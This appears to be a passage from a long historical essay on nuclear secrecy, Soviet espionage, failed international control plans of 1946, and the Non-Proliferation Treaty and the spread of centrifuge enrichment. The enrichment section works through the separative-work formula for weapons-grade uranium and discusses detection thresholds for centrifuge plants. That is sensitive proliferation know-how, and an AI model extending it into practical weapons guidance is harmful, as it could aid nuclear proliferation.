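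Groves knew that thousands of scientists would go home after the war and talk. With an official account in print, they would know what they could discuss, and he could prosecute anyone who went further. Officials also believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what the account contained anyway.

Groves's critics in the government objected that even an outline would save a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the critics were more right than Groves. In his view, Soviet managers used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers. Ord thinks the report was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because their spies had already supplied much of the same information. His point applies best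 to the few Soviet scientists who had access to the stolen papers. The engineers did not, so the published report was probably more useful to them.

Even the omissions helped Soviet readers. The first printing contained a sentence about a problem that can stall a reactor, and the editors removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion, and realized the problem was important, much as Flyorov had learned from what the Americans stopped publishing in the journals.

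Outsiders could also work out more than the government intended. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that in the autumn of 1945 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on how the bomb worked. They started from the published report and extrapolated where their knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a manuscript ready to publish, which alarmed the War Department.

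### How the leaks undid the uranium monopoly

The leaks weakened the control of uranium because there are two ways to get material for a bomb. One is to separate out uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Ord puts the cost of separation at about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The other way is to make plutonium from natural uranium in a reactor. Plutonium is a different element, so it can be extracted chemically. The American plutonium plant took about 20 percent of the budget.

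The plutonium route to a bomb had seemed closed to Soviet physicists because they had calculated in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium. In March 1943, spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Soviet physicists then reconsidered how to arrange the uranium inside the reactor and almost immediately found a layout that worked. The same month, they learned that a reactor would make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

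The Soviets still needed a design. A country without spies had to either build huge enrichment plants for a uranium bomb, which is comparatively simple to design, or work out the design of a plutonium bomb, which had been one of the hardest problems Los Alamos faced. Fuchs and Hall spared them most of that design work. The Soviet project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed, and they were reassured that the plans were not an American trick because both men had described the same bomb.

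*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, following Gordin, concludes that failing to protect information undermined the control of material. The Soviet Union's low-quality ore was good enough for making plutonium, whereas separating enough uranium-235 would have been slower and more expensive.

Plutonium spared the Soviet Union the expense of enrichment, but it did not save ore. By Ord's figures, the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium for several bombs, compared with about 10 tonnes for each uranium bomb. In 1943 the Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes, while a graphite reactor needed about 50, and the shortage held up the reactor until the hidden German stock arrived. The monopoly therefore slowed the Soviet project for a while, even though the stolen information had shown a way around part of it.

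### Forecasts, and the time that spying saved

Groves expected the Soviet Union to take as long as twenty years to build a bomb, because he thought it was short of ore and advanced industry. Many politicians and soldiers also regarded it as technically backward, according to The New York Review of Books. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, mentions an American estimate of a decade. Scientists from the project thought other countries might need as little as five years, and many opposed peacetime secrecy for that reason.

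The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The scientists had predicted the timing almost correctly, even though they didn't know about the spies. They expected Soviet physicists to work out quickly whatever was not already in the open literature. Groves had counted on production obstacles to slow the Soviets, but he misjudged the most important one, the supply of uranium, because low-grade ore was enough.

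Historians have tried to estimate how much later the test would have come without espionage:

- Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, favours two.
- Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Kurchatov himself wrote that they had provided very important guidelines for Soviet research.
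- *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without spies, but that even a small gain in time may have mattered strategically.

Rhodes bases his figure mainly on the date when Soviet scientists learned about plutonium. Their spies told them in March 1943, and without spies they would have had to wait until the Smyth Report was published in August 1945. That is a gap of 29 months, but the Soviet project was tiny for most of it. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and too little uranium for a reactor. Learning about plutonium early could not have saved all of that time. Spying probably helped more after Hiroshima, when Stalin provided the resources and the designers had a tested plan to follow.

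If spying saved the Soviet program one to two years, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from about four years to five or six. Better security could not have gained more time than that after 1945, because the bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb was possible. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets of all, since governments had been reluctant to spend vast sums on a weapon that might never work.

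### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Many American politicians still believed they could preserve the monopoly by protecting information. In 1946, while diplomats were discussing a plan for international ownership, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power. Passing on such data to harm the United States or help a foreign country could carry the death penalty.

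The category covered knowledge regardless of who produced it or where. Lawyers later called such knowledge "born secret". This caused trouble when physicists with no connection to the project started writing popular articles about the bomb. The new Atomic Energy Commission usually said "no comment", because censoring an article confirmed that the secrets in it were real, and approving one seemed to vouch for its contents.

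When Fuchs was exposed in 1950, many officials concluded that stolen ideas had given the Soviet Union its bomb and that security had to be tightened further. But Shapin notes that political vetting and compartmentalisation made it harder to staff the American laboratories just as they were starting on the hydrogen bomb. The purpose of secrecy had also changed by then, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and secrecy could only help the United States stay ahead.

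The Act also cut off Britain, which had helped start the American project. In 1941 British scientists sent Washington their report on whether a bomb was feasible. When no answer came, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why. He discovered that the head of the American uranium committee had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant's lobbying helped the project get substantial funding. Britain later wound down its own effort and sent its scientists to join the Americans.

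After the Act ended that partnership, the British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design work, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The Act mainly made Britain repeat, at its own expense, work that its scientists had already helped to do. Losing American help probably also delayed Britain, but it is unclear by how much, because a poor country recovering from the war might have moved slowly anyway.

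### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of the bomb

Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union had stolen plans, yet both took longer than the Americans to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years after it received full support. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order for a crash program, and Britain took nearly six from its decision to build a bomb.

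The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a long halt to weapons design could, in effect, uninvent the bomb. As evidence, they point out that later builders were not much faster than the first, which suggests that written information was not enough. They also interviewed American weapons designers, who described judgement that took years to acquire, such as knowing when to trust a computer calculation and when a small change to a tested weapon might matter.

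Winston Churchill made a similar point in November 1945, when he told the House of Commons that what mattered was the practical methods of production, which nobody could pass on by sending formulas. Soviet intelligence also had the chance to acquire skilled people, as Rhode Island had acquired Samuel Slater. Seborer and another spy from the project, George Koval, ended up in the Soviet Union, but distrust of them limited their usefulness.

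The later programmes may have been slow for reasons unrelated to weapons design. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had just fought a devastating war. By Ord's breakdown, Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants for enriched uranium and plutonium took about 80 percent. A country that knew exactly how to design a bomb could still have spent years building factories. This weakens the comparison between countries, but it does not show that tacit knowledge was unimportant. Ord warns that costs understate the difficulty of work that needed rare scientific talent, and running a new kind of factory also takes skill.

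Another objection is that some of the most valuable knowledge would survive any halt. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible and which routes to it work, and the Americans had started their programme without knowing either. The stolen files also covered far more than abstract principles. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that 10,000 pages are enough to convey engineering details, such as the design of machinery and plants.

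People can also recover lost or missing skills faster than expected. During the war, the American, British and Soviet projects all gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium. Ord recounts that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work soon afterwards, with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques. He thinks the wartime teams had committed too early to one basic design. The postwar machines were about 50 times as efficient as other enrichment methods.

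## The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

While General Groves and Congress guarded the American monopoly, other officials and scientists expected it to end soon. They proposed to give it up in exchange for a system that would stop every country, including the United States, from building bombs. In the most detailed version, an international body would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that make fissile material. The United States presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union answered with its own plan, but neither came into force.

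### From Bohr's appeals to a United Nations commission

Niels Bohr took the idea to heads of government before the bomb existed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's history, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations, because he expected an arms race otherwise. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance, what would happen to existing plants, or who would act first. Churchill thought that Bohr's contacts with Soviet citizens had brought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but the president mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk.

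In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that any agreement would need "actual and efficient controls", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

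Bush proposed proceeding in stages in November 1945. Countries would first share basic science, then admit inspectors and exchange information about their plants, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over Soviet diplomats. In December he took it to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In polls that September, about 70 percent of Americans had opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent doubted that the country could keep it for long.

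### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Groves, Bush and Conant were members. The committee handed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The others were Oppenheimer and three company executives. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

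The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system that could enforce a ban on bombs. They concluded that it would fail if nations kept their own atomic plants, for several reasons:

- Making fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended to do with its product.
- The inspectors would have to be numerous and intrusive. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300, and they would have to check people as well as instruments.
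- Few good scientists would want a career in policing, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind. They could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.
- Each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would itself be a reason to cheat.

The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own and run every dangerous part of atomic energy work. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from that. This covered uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production, and research on atomic explosives. Nations and firms could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run power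 reactors under licence, using fuel from the Authority.

Ownership would simplify detection, because nobody would have to prove what a mine or plant was for. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light". The Authority would still search for hidden mines, using the geologists and engineers who ran its operations. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might ask an international court to request access.

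The scheme depended on controlling the supply of uranium. The consultants argued that no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, and that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions. The first claim has held up, but the consultants, like Groves before them, overestimated how scarce the ore was. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), controlling the mines was no longer workable by the 1950s. An Authority founded in 1946 would have had to guard far more territory than its designers expected.

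The line between safe and dangerous reactors was also weaker than it looked. It relied on *denaturing*, which meant mixing fuel with another form of the same element so that it would run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but thought it would need two or three years to turn one power reactor's fuel into a few bombs. Other scientists objected soon after the report came out. Officials acknowledged their doubts in a press statement, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946), and said that Groves had convened leading project scientists to consider them. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the hope placed in denaturing was misguided. Without it, the reactor fuel that nations held would have been much closer to use in a bomb, and the Authority would have had less warning.

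### What would happen if a country seized a plant

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They wanted instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations. A country that seized those on its soil would reveal its intentions, and its rivals would have similar plants within their own borders. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small. Any arms race that followed a seizure would then start in the open and from roughly equal positions.

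This protection would take years to build, because in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. The consultants left the timetable to the negotiators and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They wrote that the order of the steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once it was running. The negotiations then broke down largely over that order.

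### Baruch's version and Gromyko's answer

In March 1946 Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may also have wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, and to keep private firms in the nuclear industry. He presented his version, with three important changes, to the United Nations commission in June.

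First, he demanded swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and said no country should be able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union could block action in the Security Council only with its veto, because the United States and its allies held most of the seats. Without the veto, Soviet leaders would have had to accept that a majority led by their main rival could lawfully punish them. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any control body to be American in practice.

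The demand probably gained the United States little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that a veto would not matter once a great power had broken the treaty, because the other countries would be free to respond as they chose and the only real sanction would be war. But Baruch had told the public that his demand about the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

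Second, Baruch wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could collect the information and then abandon the plan, losing little. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Soviet leaders therefore had a reason to refuse even if they eventually wanted international control.

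Third, Baruch left mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's licence or inspection. This weakened the consultants' warning system, because private mines would be legal and inspectors would again have to find out where their ore went.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order and put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A committee under the Security Council would monitor compliance, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have disarmed early and relied on the Soviet Union to police itself. Historians think the Soviet Union proposed the plan as propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it.

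### Who gives up what first

Each side had reason to fear that the other would stop halfway. Inspectors admitted to the Soviet Union would learn where its mines and plants were. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to prevent a Soviet bomb, and American planners struggled to choose targets because they lacked information about Soviet sites that a survey could have provided.

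Under the plan, the United States risked giving up its knowledge, and later its weapons, while the Soviet Union kept building in secret. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss it could save an industrial country as much as one year out of five. Openness would also have shown how few bombs the Americans had. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

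An example with invented numbers shows how these fears could block an agreement that both sides wanted. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes as follows, with an ordinary arms race set at zero.

| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| No agreement, and both build bombs | 0 | 0 |
| Both complete the plan, and neither has bombs | 2 | 2 |
| The Soviet Union opens its territory, then the United States keeps its bombs | 3 | −3 |
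| The United States disarms, then the Soviet Union builds bombs in secret | −3 | 3 |

Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have to open up first. The United States would then get a payoff of 2 for completing the plan and 3 for stopping, so it would stop. Soviet leaders foresee this and refuse, and both sides get 0. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have to go first, and it refuses for the same reason. Both governments would be better off completing the plan and getting 2 each, but neither order leads to that outcome.

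Soviet trust in the United States could change the result. Suppose the Soviet Union believes there is a probability *p* that the United States is sincere and will complete the plan even though it would gain more by stopping. Opening up is then worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to the Soviet Union, which is better than an arms race only if *p* is above 60 percent. Few Soviet officials can have trusted the United States that much in 1946.

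Smaller steps reduce the trust required. If the Soviet Union first revealed only a tenth of its secrets and an insincere partner then stopped cooperating, the Soviet Union would lose 0.3 instead of 3. It would need to be only about 13 percent confident that its partner was sincere. But a patient cheat would cooperate at first and stop when more was at stake. Some concessions are also hard to divide. A country that reveals the location of a plant cannot make it secret again, and a search of one-tenth of its territory tells a rival little about the rest.

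Inspection was also a problem at every stage. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Spreading the plants among nations, as the consultants proposed, would have made betrayal less damaging, but only after the Authority had built them.

### Why the negotiations failed

By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The other governments understood the abstentions as a veto. The commission's work ended in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The talks had not delayed either side's bomb programme.

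One explanation is that Stalin was determined to have the bomb. If he preferred a Soviet bomb to a world without any, then the completed plan was worse for him than no plan, and no order of steps could have produced an agreement. He committed fully to the Soviet bomb project after Hiroshima, seemed not to fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was speaking long after the events and defending his former side's conduct, but his claim fits what Stalin did. He also said Stalin knew that Truman would not give up the American bomb.

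American leaders were not strongly committed either. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Truman lost interest once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. In 1948, Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of why the plan failed, but he also blamed his own government for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, according to Summerscales. Still, no one can show that Baruch's changes prevented a deal. The Soviet government was cautiously interested in the consultants' report, but the United States never formally offered it in its original form.

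Secrecy helped make American leaders complacent. Few could challenge Groves's twenty-year forecast, because he controlled the information. Bush, Conant and Szilárd disagreed, but the project's security rules kept them from making their case widely. An arms race therefore looked safer to Washington than it was. News of Soviet spying in February 1946 then reduced public support for sharing anything.

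The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany, Iran and Turkey. Oppenheimer said in September 1947 that the basis for international control was disappearing as the two countries' "deep conflicts of interest" became clear. He had already asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The growing hostility mainly helps explain events from 1947 onward, because Stalin had made his choice in 1945.

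Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have saved it. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, or two powers equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

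They also warn that this is a single case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and that historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side. That gap weakens the claim about Stalin more than the claim about Washington, where the records show how little the leading officials were prepared to give up. The evidence more strongly supports the narrower conclusion that a better timetable alone would not have been enough, because neither leader was willing to make the concessions that control required.

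In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but leaves them in national hands. The consultants of 1946 had considered that arrangement inadequate.

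## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the spread of uranium enrichment

Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the centre of the inspection system that governments adopted instead of international ownership. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than governments expected in the 1960s, even though the machines that enrich uranium have become smaller, cheaper and easier to hide.

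### Atoms for Peace and the treaty's bargain

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would share civilian nuclear technology and help keep it out of weapons. The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

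The United States supplied civilian nuclear facilities to friendly countries before it had much control over how they would be used. By about 1960, many governments were building or planning plants that could make bomb fuel, according to Carl Robichaud's history of non-proliferation in the magazine Asterisk. Both superpowers feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and serious negotiations on a treaty began in 1965.

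The treaty took effect in 1970. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promised not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promised to accept safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

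The early treaty was "more signal than barrier," according to Robichaud's history in Asterisk. France and China joined only in 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first, some of them with active weapons programmes.

### What inspectors check

A treaty member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the operators' records with what they count and measure on site. The inspectors cannot stop a government from taking the material, but they are meant to notice it early enough for other governments to respond.

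The agency plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ..." This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235.

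The agency also estimates how quickly a prepared country could turn each material into weapon parts. It assumes one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20 percent. Inspectors should therefore verify stocks of highly enriched uranium every month.

A bomb can be made with less material than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts as a "significant quantity". George Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Governments that pay for inspections therefore have a reason to keep the higher threshold.

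Some states have accepted only partial safeguards. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, the agency checks only particular plants and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states let the agency inspect selected facilities and may withdraw material from inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### India's test and Iraq's secret programme

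In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium it had made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. The main exporting countries responded by agreeing on a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member enforces them through its own export licences. In 2008 the group made an exception that let its members trade with India, which still had not joined the treaty.

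Iraq exposed a different gap, because it belonged to the treaty and let inspectors into the sites it declared while it worked on a bomb at others. United Nations teams uncovered and destroyed the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA also learned in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

The agency had checked declarations competently, but it had little authority to look for what a government left out. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. The protocol binds only states that accept it, and about 140 have done so, according to Asterisk. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for about two years, but never ratified it.

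### Measuring the work of enrichment

An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a waste stream, the *tails*, with a lower share. The *separative work unit* (SWU) measures the effort this takes. Different kinds of plant use very different amounts of electricity to do the same separative work, so the SWU is not a unit of energy.

Let *F*, *P* and *T* be the masses in kilograms of feed, product and tails, and let *f*, *p* and *t* be their shares of uranium-235. The standard formula is:

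SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to being purely one or the other. The formula compares how well the isotopes are separated before and after enrichment.

Suppose a plant makes 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent, the level usually called weapons-grade, from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, and leaves tails at 0.3 percent. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal what comes out, so the plant needs about 5,456 kg of feed and leaves 5,431 kg of tails. The values of *V* are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed:

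25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,820 SWU

The same calculation gives the work for lower enrichment levels. Each product below contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity.

| Product | Natural uranium needed | Separative work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 kg at 4.5 percent (reactor fuel) | 5,110 kg | 3,120 SWU |
| 37.5 kg at 60 percent | 5,450 kg | 4,700 SWU |
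| 25 kg at 90 percent | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU |

Making reactor fuel takes nearly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium, and enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 97 percent. A country can do most of the work under inspection, for a lawful purpose, and decide later whether to build a bomb. The consultants of 1946 feared this when they rejected inspection of nationally owned plants.

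### Why the centrifuge was hard to control

The Manhattan Project enriched much of its uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needs about 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment work. A gas centrifuge, which separates the uranium by spinning it, needs 50 to 60. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison of the two methods by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20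 million.

Intelligence agencies could search for a diffusion plant by its size and heat. But a centrifuge plant uses about as much power per square metre as a food business, and it leaks so little gas that detectors more than a few kilometres away will miss it. Inspectors therefore need some idea of where to look.

In 1960 the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, tried to persuade Western European allies to put new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive. The United States could not do this alone, because West Germany had the most advanced programme that American experts knew of, and its work was unclassified. The commission's own staff warned that secrecy could protect only the latest improvements. The archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over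 Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts that the staff also recommended safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

By then Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who had helped make centrifuges reliable in the Soviet Union, had already carried an important part of the knowledge out of the country. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. The results contributed to new machines in the United States and Western Europe.

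The centrifuge's commercial value made it even harder to restrict. Centrifuges are the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, and the treaty lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. A plant large enough to supply one commercial reactor could instead make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power. A government can defend that expense as insurance against losing its foreign supplier, though critics of national plants argue that most countries could buy enrichment more cheaply abroad.

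### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. After India's test he copied centrifuge drawings and took them to Pakistan. Unlike Samuel Slater, who had left England with nothing on paper, Khan had the drawings and European contacts, which he used to build the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb.

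Khan then sold old Pakistani parts and designs to other governments. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987, and Libya became a customer later. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a trap. It hired disaffected German engineers instead, and with their help tested a modified Urenco centrifuge shortly before the Gulf War began in January 1991. North Korea, which sold missiles to some of the same states, also dealt with Khan. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

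The buyers had different results. Libya never got a working enrichment plant. It renounced its programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States, and most of the equipment went to America. Iran kept its programme secret for more than 15 years, until outsiders revealed it in August 2002. It suspended enrichment in 2003 during negotiations with European governments and resumed in 2006. The Security Council demanded that July that it stop, but Iran continued.

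The suppliers' rules depended on governments recognising a suspicious sale, and the network got around them by dealing in drawings and parts through private middlemen. Pakistan, where the network was based, was not a member of the suppliers' group.

### Kemp's argument that export controls no longer work

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that breaking up networks like Khan's would not solve the problem, because nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp's evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

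Centrifuges became easier to build because ordinary industry improved while the machine stayed the same. Tools that were state of the art in the 1950s later became common. Kemp says in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. He wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a desire for status.

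In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins is sympathetic to Kemp's argument but stresses that Kemp does not call controls worthless. Jenkins notes that controls force a country to develop its own machines and spend time fixing the faults, and can also keep it from building high-performance models. These effects count as success if the aim is delay.

Khan's sales to Iran and Libya also fit poorly with Kemp's argument, since both countries had less reason to pay a smuggler if centrifuges were easy to build at home. Even with drawings and parts, Iran lost machines to mistakes as simple as handling them without gloves. Kemp could answer that buying was just quicker, and that other countries in his sample managed without a seller. But the known cases don't show how a poor country with weak industry would fare alone, and his claim about "nearly all states" depends on that.

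Kemp accepts that some governments cannot run a research programme. He cites Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back, and says technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls may therefore matter most against badly run programmes.

Other countries in Kemp's study, such as Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. This is his best evidence that something besides technology has limited the number of nuclear states.

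### Kennedy's forecast and what happened

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow as costs fell.

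By the end of 1973 only China and Israel had done so. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built six weapons. The other four countries on the list never built any, but Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on it, did. Counting the four countries that already had the bomb when Kennedy spoke, ten states have built nuclear weapons and nine still have them.

South Africa is the exception. It began dismantling its weapons in 1989, as the Cold War was ending and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule, and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances. From the 1950s on, about a dozen countries, including Canada, Sweden and Australia, seriously considered or pursued a bomb, and most of them stopped.

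Kennedy was more accurate about how many countries would be able to build a bomb. Asterisk's history counts about two dozen that keep some capacity to build one as a hedge. Kennedy's advisers had assumed that countries able to build the weapon would do so, but most chose not to.

The gap between the 25 nuclear states forecast and the nine that exist does not measure what the treaty achieved, because the forecast itself helped persuade the superpowers to act and some countries would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, before the suppliers' group existed. As a narrower measure, Jenkins counts nine states known or suspected to have broken the rules after joining the treaty, and says all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. North Korea does not fit this record. It joined in 1985, cheated while a member, announced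 its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

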